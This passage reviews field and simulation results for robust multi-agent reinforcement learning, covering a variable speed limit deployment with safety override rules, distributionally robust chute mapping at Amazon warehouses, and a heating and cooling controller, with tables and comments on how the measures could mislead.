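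On the road, several variables are uncertain at once. The sensors report averages over a period, so the readings are always somewhat late. Drivers, vehicles and weather differ from those in the simulator. The reward only approximates what the operator wants. It encourages speed limits that match the traffic, slow drivers down gradually and stay high when the road is clear, but it doesn't count crashes.

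A sensor fault can also spread between agents. Each agent receives readings from its own sensor and that of the next agent upstream, along with the choice of the next agent downstream. One faulty sensor therefore gives faulty readings to two agents, and their choices influence the agents upstream.

A safety rule prevents each sign from showing more than 10 mph above the next sign ahead, which both spreads and limits the damage from a false reading. If a false reading makes one agent choose 30 mph on an open road, the three signs behind it can show at most 40, 50 and 60, so a single fault slows traffic for about a mile and a half. The rule limits the opposite error, which is more dangerous. If a sensor in a traffic jam wrongly reports a clear road, its sign still can't exceed the sign ahead by more than 10 mph.

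Another rule keeps the posted limits close to the measured speed of traffic. It presumably uses the same sensors as the policy, in which case it can't catch sensor errors. The learned policy controlled the signs up to 98% of the time, and the safety rules overrode it the rest of the time.

The new system was 14% more accurate than the road's previous algorithm in warning drivers of slow traffic ahead, and it cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%. The detailed traffic data for checking the warnings covered seven of the 67 signs. The crash rate fell by 26% from one year to the next, and the rate of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, fell by 50%. These figures are preliminary, and a comparison between years can't separate the effect of the system from that of other changes on the road.

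*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same system, measured the mismatch between simulated and real data and concluded that the policy was robust to it. The deployment is strong evidence that a team of trained agents can work for months under several uncertainties at once. However, the researchers evaluated the policy together with its safety rules, and the results don't show how much each uncertainty reduced performance.

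### Changing demand in a warehouse

Some operational problems have so far been studied only in simulation with real data. At Amazon's sorting warehouses, mobile robots carry parcels to chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. When a destination has too few chutes, its parcels recirculate. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) model each destination as an agent that requests chutes. They divide four years of arrival data into 21 groups by week of the year and train the agents for whichever group gives the lowest expected reward for the current state and action.

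Training took about 924 hours when it searched all the groups at every step, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the worst group. They first tested the method in a small simulation with ten chutes, 20 destinations and nine groups. The table shows how many of about 12,000 parcels had to go around again, averaged over the groups.

| Training | Parcels sent around again | Share |
|---|---|---|
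| Ordinary | 259 | 2.16% |
| Randomly chosen group | 187 | 1.56% |
| Predicted worst group | 68 | 0.56% |
| Separate policy for each group | 63 | 0.53% |

Choosing a group at random is in effect domain randomisation over demand, so the second and third rows compare it directly with worst-case training. Worst-case training did far better, even on average performance, which randomisation is supposed to favour. The random version had probably not finished learning, because a fully trained average-case policy should not do so much worse on average. Robustness reduced performance only slightly here, since a policy made for each group saved only five more parcels.

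In a larger simulation with 187 chutes and 120 destinations, the robust method cut the recirculation rate by 80% on average. The number of recirculated parcels fell by only 34%, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. Some of the gain may also come from broader training data, because the robust policy trained on groups from several years and the ordinary policy trained on a single year.

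Demand affects both the reward at each step and the next state, so one cause again disturbs two variables. The method picks the group that is worst for the immediate reward, which may not be the group that causes the most trouble later. It can also switch groups at every step, so the agents may face December demand at noon and June demand five minutes later. Real seasons don't change like this, and the agents would probably need less caution if the method kept one group for the whole day.

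Qu and colleagues tried this kind of group training on a simulated heating and cooling system and got rather different results. The table shows normalised reward for agents whose team value is the sum of their individual values. "TV" is their method, which uses an uncertainty set based on total variation distance.

| Training | New season | New season and climate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.440 |
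| Worst group | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| TV | 0.898 | 0.627 |

Training for the worst group made performance much worse when only the season changed, but better when the climate changed too. The TV method did well in both cases. With the other two ways of combining the agents' values, the TV method's advantage when both season and climate changed was small compared with the variation between training runs.

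Both changes affect the dynamics, so this test does not show how faults in different variables combine. Qu and colleagues also tested new climates without a new season, but they present those results in a chart covering several climates of different severity, so it is hard to tell whether the fall from 0.877 to 0.440 is more than the two changes would cause separately.
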